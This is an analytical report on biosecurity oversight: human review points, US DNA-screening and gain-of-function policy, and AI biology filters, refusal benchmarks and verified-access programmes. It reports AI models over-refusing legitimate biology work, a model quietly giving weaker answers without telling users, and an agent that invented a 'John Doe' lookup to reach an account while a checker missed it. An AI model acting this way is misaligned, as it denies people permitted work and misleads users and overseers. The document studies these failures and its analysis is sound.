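The approach works less well for research that isn't about a particular pathogen. A scientist comparing how hundreds of viruses evade immunity would need a very long certificate, and a newly designed protein may not belong to any named organism. A new virus would also cause delays, as it would under the Biosecurity Data Levels, because no existing certificate would name it.

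## Human review points: how they work and what they delay

When a new virus appears that isn't listed on any certificate, someone has to decide whether a laboratory may work on it. The stage at which this human review happens determines how much the reviewer can know and what has to stop in the meantime.

The table compares the main places to put a human review point. Its last three rows draw on the practice of DNA synthesis companies and on the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) issued in July for institutions that receive federal money.

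| Review point | What triggers it | Who decides | What they know | Deadline and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | An application for a high-risk tool or dataset | The host's staff or an expert committee | The applicant's credentials and planned project | Carter and Butchello set neither |
| When an output is flagged | A worrying output, or repeated flags | A reviewer working for the host | The output, the declared purpose and the account's history | Feldman and colleagues leave both to the host |
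| Before a DNA order | A match with a sequence of concern | The supplier's staff | The sequence, the customer and any approval from the customer's institution | Left to the supplier, but a refused customer can try another |
| Before an experiment | A plan that could make a pathogen more dangerous | The funding agency, advised by a federal review board | The full plan, with its risks, benefits and safeguards | A 90-day target for the board, and no appeal route |
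| Before publication | A manuscript that describes such an experiment | The journal's editor | The results, and the precautions the authors describe | The policy sets neither, but authors can try another journal |

A review before access happens once, often before the researcher depends on the tool, so a week's wait may be tolerable, but the reviewer sees only a plan. Someone reviewing a flagged output can see what the user is doing, but by then the work has stopped and the researcher needs an answer within hours. That reviewer also reads unpublished research, which a drug company may refuse to allow.

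A deadline needs a rule for what happens when reviewers miss it. If late requests are approved automatically, an attacker can time a request for when reviewers are busiest. If they are rejected automatically, an understaffed service will turn away honest users without anyone deciding to. I expect most services to need both rules.

 Late low-risk requests could go through with extra logging, and late high-risk ones could pass to a second reviewer.

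### Before DNA is made or a robot runs

Suppliers' checks on DNA orders are the most established review before a physical step. Under the 2024 US framework, software should compare each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with sequences of concern (Center for Health Security, 2025). Suppliers may exempt a sequence that meets the definition of a sequence of concern but poses no known risk, which can keep harmless orders out of the reviewers' queue.

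On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a stricter policy on synthetic DNA. As 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen sequences of 50 base pairs or more. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, gives the dates for researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines. The policy still does not cover buyers without federal funding, and NTI urges Congress to close this gap in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

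Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told reporters that an attacker could still order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Each supplier's reviewer would see only one harmless-looking piece, so more careful review would not solve this. To detect the attack, suppliers would have to share order data, which customers may want to keep secret.

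Laboratory robots make it harder to decide what a person should approve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which AI models write a protocol, translate it into instructions for a two-armed robot and look for mistakes as the robot works. BioMARS grew cells about as well as people do by hand. A reviewer who had to approve every instruction would see hundreds of movements that mean little on their own. It makes more sense to approve the whole experiment, including its organism, materials and purpose, and to require a new approval if the system changes any of them.

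The July policy also puts its main check at the physical step. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. It does cover proposals to make the designed agent. Computational biologists therefore avoid a long wait, but a dangerous design could circulate before anyone proposes to build it.

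Journals could catch some of those designs. The policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous experiments, but doesn't require it. For laboratory work, review at this stage comes too late to prevent an accident and can only limit how many people learn the details.

### Why spare capacity matters

Suppose a team of reviewers can clear 50 cases a day. In a simple queueing model, where cases arrive at random and vary in how long they take, the average time from arrival to decision is

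days per case = 1 / (cases cleared per day − cases arriving per day)

If a team can review 50 cases a day, a case takes 0.1 day on average when 40 arrive daily, and a full day when 49 arrive. Above 50, the backlog keeps growing. At 60 arrivals a day, about 300 cases are waiting after a month. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is general. Reviewers who are busy 98% of the time have almost no chance to catch up after a bad day.

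A small change to a trigger can therefore have a large effect on delays. If the team already receives 49 cases a day, a slightly more sensitive classifier that adds two more will give it more than it can review. Removing triggers that almost never lead to a refusal could bring arrivals down to 40 a day and cut the average delay by 90%. Hiring enough reviewers to clear 60 cases a day would reduce the delay by about as much.

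Delays in human review affect security as well as convenience. If a flagged user's account stays open during review, the earlier cap of 100 requests a day lets them collect 100 more answers in a one-day delay, but only 10 in a 2.4-hour delay.

A fast lane lets urgent cases go first. Suppose five of the 49 daily cases qualify, and reviewers interrupt other work when one arrives. The urgent cases then take 0.02 days on average, and the other 44 take 1.11 days instead of one, which is an acceptable delay. But if 40 of the 49 qualify, the remaining nine take five days on average. The criteria for the fast lane should therefore be narrow and easy to verify, such as a request from a public health agency, since anyone can say that their work is urgent.

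Exempting low-risk work from review saves more time than reordering the queue. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes something similar for biosafety committees, which review laboratory work at universities and other institutions. It would extend oversight to all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The current rules cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, and the draft would add natural disease-causing agents, toxins and prions, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). Committees' queues could become shorter or longer, depending on whether the exemptions remove more cases than the wider scope adds.

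### Outbreaks

An outbreak produces a surge of requests just when delay does the most harm. Suppose a team can review about 50 requests a day, and arrivals double from 40 to 80 a day for 30 days. By the end of the month, the team has a backlog of about 900 cases, and a new request waits 18 days. After arrivals return to normal, the team needs another 90 days to clear the backlog.

The July policy allows an expedited review of no more than 30 days. The head of the funding agency, or a representative, must request it in consultation with two senior White House officials. The work must be needed to respond to a declared emergency, or be critical to national security.

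That would have been slow for COVID-19. The United States declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, three weeks after scientists shared the first genome. A review that began that day and took the full 30 days would have ended on 1 March, 51 days after the genome appeared. The national security route could have started earlier, but only if officials had already recognised the danger.

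The expedited route also can't help work that reviewers decide is prohibited. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The policy says it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. But vaccine researchers may want to know which mutations let a virus escape immunity, and an experiment that creates such mutants could fall into a banned category.

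Regulators could instead approve laboratories in advance. A laboratory with suitable containment and a good record might receive standing permission for certain experiments on any newly discovered virus for 60 days, with a review afterwards. This would avoid the wait for a panel and, unlike an automatic exemption for new viruses, would not open the work to everyone.

### The record of dual-use review in the United States

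US rules on dual-use biology at first required review of only a narrow set of projects. The University of Iowa's *Process for Institutional Review of Life Sciences Research* describes the steps under these earlier rules. A committee checked whether a project involved any of the listed pathogens or toxins, then whether it could have any of the listed effects. If both were true, the committee assessed the risk and, where necessary, drafted a plan to reduce it. The institution had 30 days to notify the funding agency of the outcome. A list makes it clear which projects need review, but it misses dangerous experiments on unlisted organisms.

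In 2017 the US government added the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. It required a further review before funding work that was expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The health department reviewed only a handful of projects under the framework. The low number could mean that such experiments are rare, that scientists avoided them, or that the criteria for review missed some, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

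The United States Government combined the earlier policies into a single framework in May 2024. A year later an executive order called for its replacement. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was unclear how this category related to the older ones. NIH nevertheless acted at once. According to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine, NIH would end funding for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was in place.

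The order put forty projects on hold, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Critics saw this as a sign that the order had caught low-risk work. That is plausible for many of the projects, but drug-resistant tuberculosis is much harder to treat, so an experiment that creates resistance could deserve a close look. Someone has to read each project to tell which kind it is.

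The July 2026 policy replaced the list of pathogens with seven dangerous outcomes, such as increased transmissibility or resistance to treatment. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of them, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only has the potential to do so can go ahead after these steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project might qualify.
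2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan that ensures the work will not cross into the banned category.
4. A single federal board, separate from the funding agencies, makes a recommendation, and the agency then decides.

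The board should finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The 90 days start only when the board has the documents, so the researcher's total wait will be longer. If work already under way may meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours.

Reviewers may find it hard to agree on which projects have the "potential" described in the policy, which defines it as an outcome that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". If one reviewer takes that to mean 1% and another 10%, they will disagree about every project whose likelihood falls between the two. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said that the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

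The process can also miss cases, because it depends on the researcher's own statement. Funding agencies must check the statements for proposals they are considering, and the board may audit up to 25% of negative statements each year. A wrong one therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of being in a random audit, and the auditors would still have to spot the mistake. The penalty, a loss of federal funding for up to five years, may encourage honesty more than the audit does.

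The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the shorter period and kept the flagged projects on hold until NIH had its own rules. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for that guidance. Some scientists had therefore been waiting for well over a year, far longer than the 90 days planned for a review.

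The rules could also change again. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Each change makes institutions retrain staff and rewrite procedures, and the same people often handle several sets of rules. 王 reports that Esvelt expects the new DNA policy alone to add greatly to biosafety officers' work.

### Approval by habit

Because attackers are rare, a reviewer will probably see mostly innocent cases, and may approve hundreds in a row and stop reading closely. Pressure to keep up makes this worse. Five reviewers who each work eight hours a day and together clear 50 cases have 48 minutes per case. If 60 cases arrive in a day and managers allow no backlog, that falls to 40 minutes. A service can therefore report short waiting times while its reviews become less thorough.

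Some decisions depend on context that software doesn't have. For example, a broad rule put the tuberculosis projects on hold, and only a closer reading could show which were dangerous. This is a reason to send reviewers only the cases where a person's judgement could change the decision, rather than every case.

Incentives can also make reviewers too cautious. The July policy punishes institutions that miss dangerous research but not those that delay harmless research. A cautious committee will refer doubtful projects to the federal board, whose queue will grow. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research, 虎嗅网 reports. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, states that the policy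 is not intended to impede basic or applied research, but researchers may still avoid topics that put their funding at risk.

A service can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing invented dangerous cases with the real ones. If reviewers approve 20 of 100 such cases, their true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%. The service can also add invented harmless cases to measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse. It can measure how often reviewers agree by having two of them judge some cases independently.

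### Automatic checks on AI agents

Software could take over some reviews, especially when an AI agent acts too quickly for a person to follow. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents that handled customer service for an airline and a shop. Another AI model checked the agents' actions. The tasks had nothing to do with science, but the arrangement resembles a review before each step of an experiment. If the checker rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again, but after three rejections the last attempt went through anyway.

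The checks had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed, and only slightly increased how many they completed without breaking a rule. When it had no checker, the smaller of two models completed 28.7% of the airline tasks, but only 0.7% without a violation. With a checker, it completed 26.0%, and 5.3% without a violation, which was the highest violation-free rate in any of the tests. A checker that also had the company's detailed rules did no better. The agents with checkers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which raises the cost of running them.

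Most violations involved invented information. In one case, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the system gave it access to an account.

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted 94% of forbidden actions in one set of shop tasks. They conclude that checkers spot violations well and that agents recover badly from a rejection. The first claim is doubtful, because agents in the same set completed 20.9% of tasks while committing a violation and only 0.6% without one. The three-rejection rule can't explain this, since agents reached the limit in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a checker. The checker probably missed many invented details that looked normal.

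Both models were small, and the best current ones may recover much better, but the remedy Sah and colleagues propose is still relevant to laboratories. They suggest having ordinary software confirm that every customer number an agent uses came from an earlier lookup. A laboratory could likewise require every sample number, organism and approval in a robot's instructions to match its records. Software can do this without fatigue, which would leave human reviewers more time to consider whether the experiment should happen at all.

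## How often legitimate biology questions are blocked

Software makes almost every access decision on a busy AI service, because no team of reviewers could read millions of requests. Legitimate researchers therefore encounter the software's mistakes more often than those of human reviewers. Claude Fable 5 is an unusually well-documented example, because Anthropic knowingly made its biology filter too broad and narrowed it two months later.

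### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. In the launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic said it no longer trusted such a narrow filter because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific tasks. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so users still got an answer, but from a less capable model.

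Anthropic told users whenever this happened. Fortune (2026) contrasted these open redirections with Fable's limits on AI development work, where the model would give a weaker answer without telling the user. A visible fallback at least lets a scientist rephrase the question or go elsewhere. The switch was harder to see in Anthropic's coding tool. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log, and outside testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

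Anthropic said that its safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so this average is a poor guide to how often biologists are blocked. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The higher GPQA score includes Opus 4.8's answers to the questions that Fable refused, so the filter must have blocked at least 37% of the set.

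The same figures suggest that the fallback lowered scores only slightly on exam questions, since the two models together still got 93% right. It may have lowered them more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long multi-step tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The two groups contained different tasks, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap.

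The filter also flagged requests that were not about biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a program that estimates how active genes are from RNA sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) recounts asking Fable on launch day to plan a translation of the program into another programming language. Fable immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The genetic vocabulary in the request probably triggered the filter.

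*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. These are anecdotes, but they fit the Vals AI result.

### How the revised filter works

The filter is a classifier that in effect ranks requests and answers by how dangerous they look and blocks everything beyond a boundary set by the developer. Anthropic divides this scale into four groups: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. The boundary lies on the benign side of dual-use, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely benign, a group Anthropic calls the safety margin.

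The margin is a precaution against the classifier's errors. An attacker may disguise a dangerous request as coursework, and a wide margin may still catch it, but it also catches real coursework that looks the same. At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology.

If a developer raises the risk threshold at which a classifier blocks questions, fewer legitimate questions are blocked but more dangerous ones get through. Retraining can improve how the classifier ranks questions by risk. If it learns to tell a question about a blood test from one about growing a virus, the developer can stop blocking the first without allowing the second.

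Anthropic tried to improve the classifier's ranking before it moved the boundary. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Staff then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it.

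Anthropic announced on 7 August that, in its tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and clinicians should get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

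The 85% figure may therefore reflect very little improvement for working biologists. Suppose 90 of every 100 fallbacks at launch came from patients, students and other everyday users, and 10 from professional researchers. Letting through 85 of the everyday requests would match Anthropic's figure without helping any researchers.

The announcement also doesn't give the rate at which the new classifier misses dangerous requests, only that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. In terms of the cost-benefit model, the revision clearly lowered the burden on legitimate users, but the published figures don't show whether it also stops fewer malicious ones. Publishing the miss rate on a secret set of test questions would show this without helping attackers much.

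### Later versions

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the Fable models up to version 5.2, still advises against using them for professional biology. A large fraction of dual-use requests now fall back to Opus 5, which has its own safeguards and may also block them. Scientists in the restricted fields can apply for verified access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

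According to the help page, the classifier checks everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so an uploaded paper can trigger a block even if the researcher's question is harmless. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation.

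Anthropic also charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer appears, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake, whereas cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are free. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That would be a large change since June, but Anthropic gives no rate and compares biology only with its other categories.

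### Was it right to start with a broad filter?

Anthropic defends its original biology filter by arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and analysts who never ask about biology, and that blocking too little could have been catastrophic. The revised filter arrived about eight weeks after launch, so its estimate of the delay seems credible. For a few of those weeks nobody had access to the model, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw it on 12 June.

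Biologists lost little from the early launch compared with a delayed one, because they would have had no access to Fable either way and could still use Opus 4.8. Launching early also gave Anthropic real examples of false positives. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days partly to find and reduce them.

Critics instead compare the launch with a narrower filter, which could have allowed requests that don't help anyone make a weapon, such as explaining a blood test or rewriting Patro's program. A rough exemption for a few plainly harmless subjects might have taken days rather than weeks, although Anthropic would still have had to check that attackers couldn't use it to disguise harmful requests. Patro concluded that Fable was not useful for research-level computer science, which suggests that an unpredictable filter can put people off a model even in fields the filter was not meant to cover.

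Anthropic's argument is convincing for a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts, because the people who benefited from the early launch already have the model. Virologists and drug designers are still waiting for an ordinary account that works in their field.

### BioTIER: refusals on both sides of the line

Anthropic's figures cover only its own filter, on a test it chose. *BioTIER*, published in July 2026, compares 52 models from ten developers, but not Fable 5, on the same 542 questions. Besides the two restricted sets described earlier, it has 144 questions that a model should answer for anyone. Ten of the 24 themes in this third set were deliberately chosen to be close to dangerous topics. They include general questions about virology, biosafety and the history of biological weapons.

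The testers put each question to each model ten times. They counted an attempt as a refusal if the developer's filter stopped the request or the reply didn't substantively answer the question. Three other AI models judged the replies by majority vote and were unanimous about 96% of the time.

Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of these questions and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, mostly on themes close to the boundary between permitted and restricted. Refusal rates on the restricted questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Sonnet 4.6.

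However, the strictest models refused harmless borderline questions while leaving one dangerous subject mostly unblocked. Nearly half of the restricted questions that the four top scorers answered came from this subject, which the testers keep secret for safety, and some of these models answered as many as 83% of the questions on it. A wider safety margin wouldn't fix this gap, but written rules that named the subject might.

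Results also changed within weeks. When the testers reran four models on 2 July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% on restricted questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and xAI's Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. On permitted questions, none of the four changed by more than about two percentage points. Gemini's improvement seems to have come from a new filter outside the model, because almost all its refusals now came from that filter and none had before.

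*BioTIER* takes Gemini's result as evidence that more safety need not mean less usefulness. That is encouraging, but the permitted questions were already easy for Gemini, so the burden on specialists could grow without affecting the results on those questions.

The scoring also assumes an unverified user. A verified scientist should get answers to the 149 dual-use questions, so for that user a model that scores 100% wrongly refuses 37% of the restricted set. Prompts involving officially regulated pathogens are tagged, so a developer could still refuse those even for verified users. SecureBio concedes that nobody has systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI in biology.

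### Protein design: the same request with a different target

In May 2026, before Fable 5 appeared, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models react to the task or to the danger. It used 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. One task asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein involved in cancer in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin on a US control list in the high-risk version.

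The table sets their results beside BioTIER's for five models. Where BioTIER has two figures, the second is from the July run.

| Model | *BioTIER*: permitted questions refused | *BioTIER*: restricted questions refused | Weidener and colleagues: benign targets refused | Weidener and colleagues: high-risk targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 95.5% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 96.4% | 32.3% | 100% |
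| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 67.2%, then 52.3% | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 45.5%, then 73.5% | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Under 5% | 80.2%, then 68.0% | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on which questions are asked. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's permitted questions but refused more than half of the design tasks on ordinary human proteins. It refused benign design tasks slightly more often than borderline ones. A protein engineer would therefore find it nearly unusable, even though it would seem open to a student. Grok 4.20's refusals came closest to tracking risk, rising from 3.0% for benign targets to 54.0% for borderline and 81.7% for high-risk ones. Gemini's figures predate its new filter, so they may no longer hold.

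Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign requests, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Weidener and colleagues point out that the stricter version detected no more dual-use requests, but the test couldn't have shown an improvement because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Refusing all of them also isn't obviously right, since a protein that binds a bacterial toxin could be an antidote.

One result looks unreliable. Weidener and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, refused 91.5% of benign requests, yet it refused fewer than 30% of dangerous ones in BioTIER. Different questions alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

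### AI agents

A refusal does more damage when an AI agent is working through a long analysis, because one blocked step can end the whole task. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of steps at random, a 20-step task has a 33% chance of hitting at least one block.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hide a hazard. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind cobra toxin, which an antivenom developer might make. One task with a hidden hazard is a request to produce a protein whose sequence, in an attached file, is that of a toxin.

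Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. This is partly because the benchmark was designed with many alarming words in the routine tasks and none in the hazardous ones. But real attackers would also avoid such words, so the weakness matters outside the benchmark too.

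Most of the refusals came from the companies' external filters. OpenAI's filter stopped 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks before they reached the model, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues expect better results from agents that reason about the biology instead of screening words, but their evidence for this is thin. When they asked agents to judge the tasks rather than do them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% before. GPT-5.5 also rejected a third of the routine tasks that got past the filter.

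Some refusals of routine tasks may be defensible, since the tasks are dual-use and not perfectly safe, but refusing them means applying a stricter standard than the journals that published the work. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should have different standards. BioTIER's middle set follows the same logic.

### What refusal rates leave out

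These tests measure how often models block harmless questions, so they can show that one model blocks more than another or that a filter improved between May and July. Estimating the burden on a particular laboratory also requires knowing which questions its scientists ask and how often. Experts chose the questions in all three benchmarks for being informative, so the averages don't describe ordinary use.

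Fallback counts also can't show what a scientist does after a refusal. Rephrasing the question may take only a minute, and Patro eventually finished translating salmon despite the refusal on launch day. Another researcher might drop an idea or move to a model with weaker safeguards. If they switch models, the developer loses a user and nobody is safer. If enough biologists leave, the original service will have fewer fallbacks, and its filter will appear to have improved.

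A developer could learn more by tracking what users do after a block, for instance how many rephrase, accept the weaker answer or stop using the service for biology. To measure lost research, it could give a randomly chosen half of its approved laboratories access without the filter for several months and compare what the two groups complete. The trial would miss laboratories that had already left, so someone would have to survey them separately.

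## Verified-access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic run verified-access programmes, which both companies usually call "trusted access". The company vets an organisation, such as a laboratory, and then gives its staff a model with fewer restrictions on biology.

### OpenAI's four programmes

OpenAI has four programmes for biologists. Two cover its ordinary models, and two give access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences.

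OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a programme for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. An institution requests an application from its account representative, and OpenAI reviews its biosafety and security controls and its proposed work. Laboratories without a service agreement can't apply because they have no account representative. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

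The second route to the ordinary models starts with an online form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI must be able to verify the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. The approved uses are broad and include developing vaccines and diagnostics, analysing genomes, public health work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means checking a biotech company's science before investing in it. But each customer may do only what its approved application describes.

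GPT-Rosalind is for more advanced research. At its launch on 16 April 2026, only Enterprise customers in the United States could apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. In one test, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics helped compare the model with 57 past scores from human experts, using unpublished RNA sequences. The model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at designing new ones. Taking the best of ten overstates its typical performance, but biologists without access still miss out on a useful tool.

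During the preview, organisations applied through OpenAI's *Request access* form. They needed a research purpose with clear public benefit, a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by staff and a named person accountable for safety. They also had to limit access to people with a defined need for the model and remove it promptly when that need ended. The person who submitted the form then went through a government ID check.

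OpenAI ended the preview on 11 September and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers frontier work and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organisations. Discovery customers need a further review to move to the Research tier.

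After OpenAI has completed its reviews and given approval, a verified owner or administrator at the organisation must still accept the terms and authorise activation. Someone must then add the approved users. OpenAI warns that one role in a workspace can grant a permission that another role withholds. A careless administrator could therefore give a colleague access to the model by mistake.

Only laboratories at US universities can apply for a separate academic plan, which offers free seats but no API access. The head of the laboratory or another designated lead applies, and approval doesn't automatically extend to other laboratories at the same university. A laboratory at a university in Kenya would instead need an Enterprise or Business agreement, and OpenAI lists no route for a scientist without an organisation.

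The fourth programme, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, launched in May 2026 and works more like a research grant. It offers free API access to GPT-Rosalind for defensive work, such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks or developing treatments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI supports vetted developers who build tools for early warning, diagnostics and vaccine development. Academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams can apply, as can small and medium-sized companies. Applicants describe who will do what, why the project matters, how they will share the results and what it will cost.

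OpenAI reviews these proposals as they arrive but says it receives too many to give detailed feedback on those it turns down. A rejected team can submit a revised proposal, but it may not know whether OpenAI thought the project dangerous or just uninteresting, and so whether to improve the safeguards or the idea. OpenAI also favours projects that share their results widely, which suits an epidemic forecast better than a list of mutations that help a virus evade a vaccine.

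### What an approved organisation agrees to

The terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research show how much of the supervision OpenAI passes to its customers. Much of it concerns insiders, people who misuse access that they hold legitimately. The form asks customers to declare that they have:

- misconduct policies and a way to report concerns, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls on insider risk, for example regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties for people with special privileges
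- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme

Separation of duties means that no one person controls a whole sensitive process. For instance, the person who grants access to the model would not also check how people use it. A drug company probably has such arrangements already. A start-up with three employees can hardly divide these duties, and its founder may end up monitoring their own use.

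OpenAI can ask for supporting documents before or after approval, and a false statement is a material breach of the contract. But the terms don't provide for inspections, so a customer could have excellent written policies that nobody follows.

A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorised access or misuse, and any violation of the terms. This rule depends on someone becoming suspicious, so a stolen account can go unreported for as long as nobody notices the theft.

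The customer also agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means paying the damages and legal costs if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI. Government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise are exempt. The indemnity gives institutions a financial reason to supervise their staff, but it is weakest for the worst disasters. If misuse caused $10 billion of damage, a university with $1 billion in assets could pay at most a tenth, and a start-up almost nothing.

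OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, or impose new conditions, "in its sole discretion". The terms don't describe an appeal process. A customer that reports a small breach therefore risks losing the service, so it has the same reason to stay quiet as an institution would under Know Your Scientist.

OpenAI also limits Discovery and Research to internal work by authorised staff, and forbids GPT-Rosalind customers to offer the model to outsiders through a product, an AI agent or another service. Without such a rule, an AI company may know the identity of a platform that passes on requests, but not the identities of the people making them. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some of the requests Anthropic investigated had come through a platform serving numerous life scientists.

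### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic opened its own programme later. On 27 August 2026, it said researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models because Fable would continue to block professional biology. It was working with the US government on access to the stronger Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants.

In the same announcement, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. To qualify, the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution had to pass a verification check, and could then add other members of the laboratory. Passing the check did not change the safeguards, so a virologist could receive a subscription and still find that Fable wouldn't help with virology.

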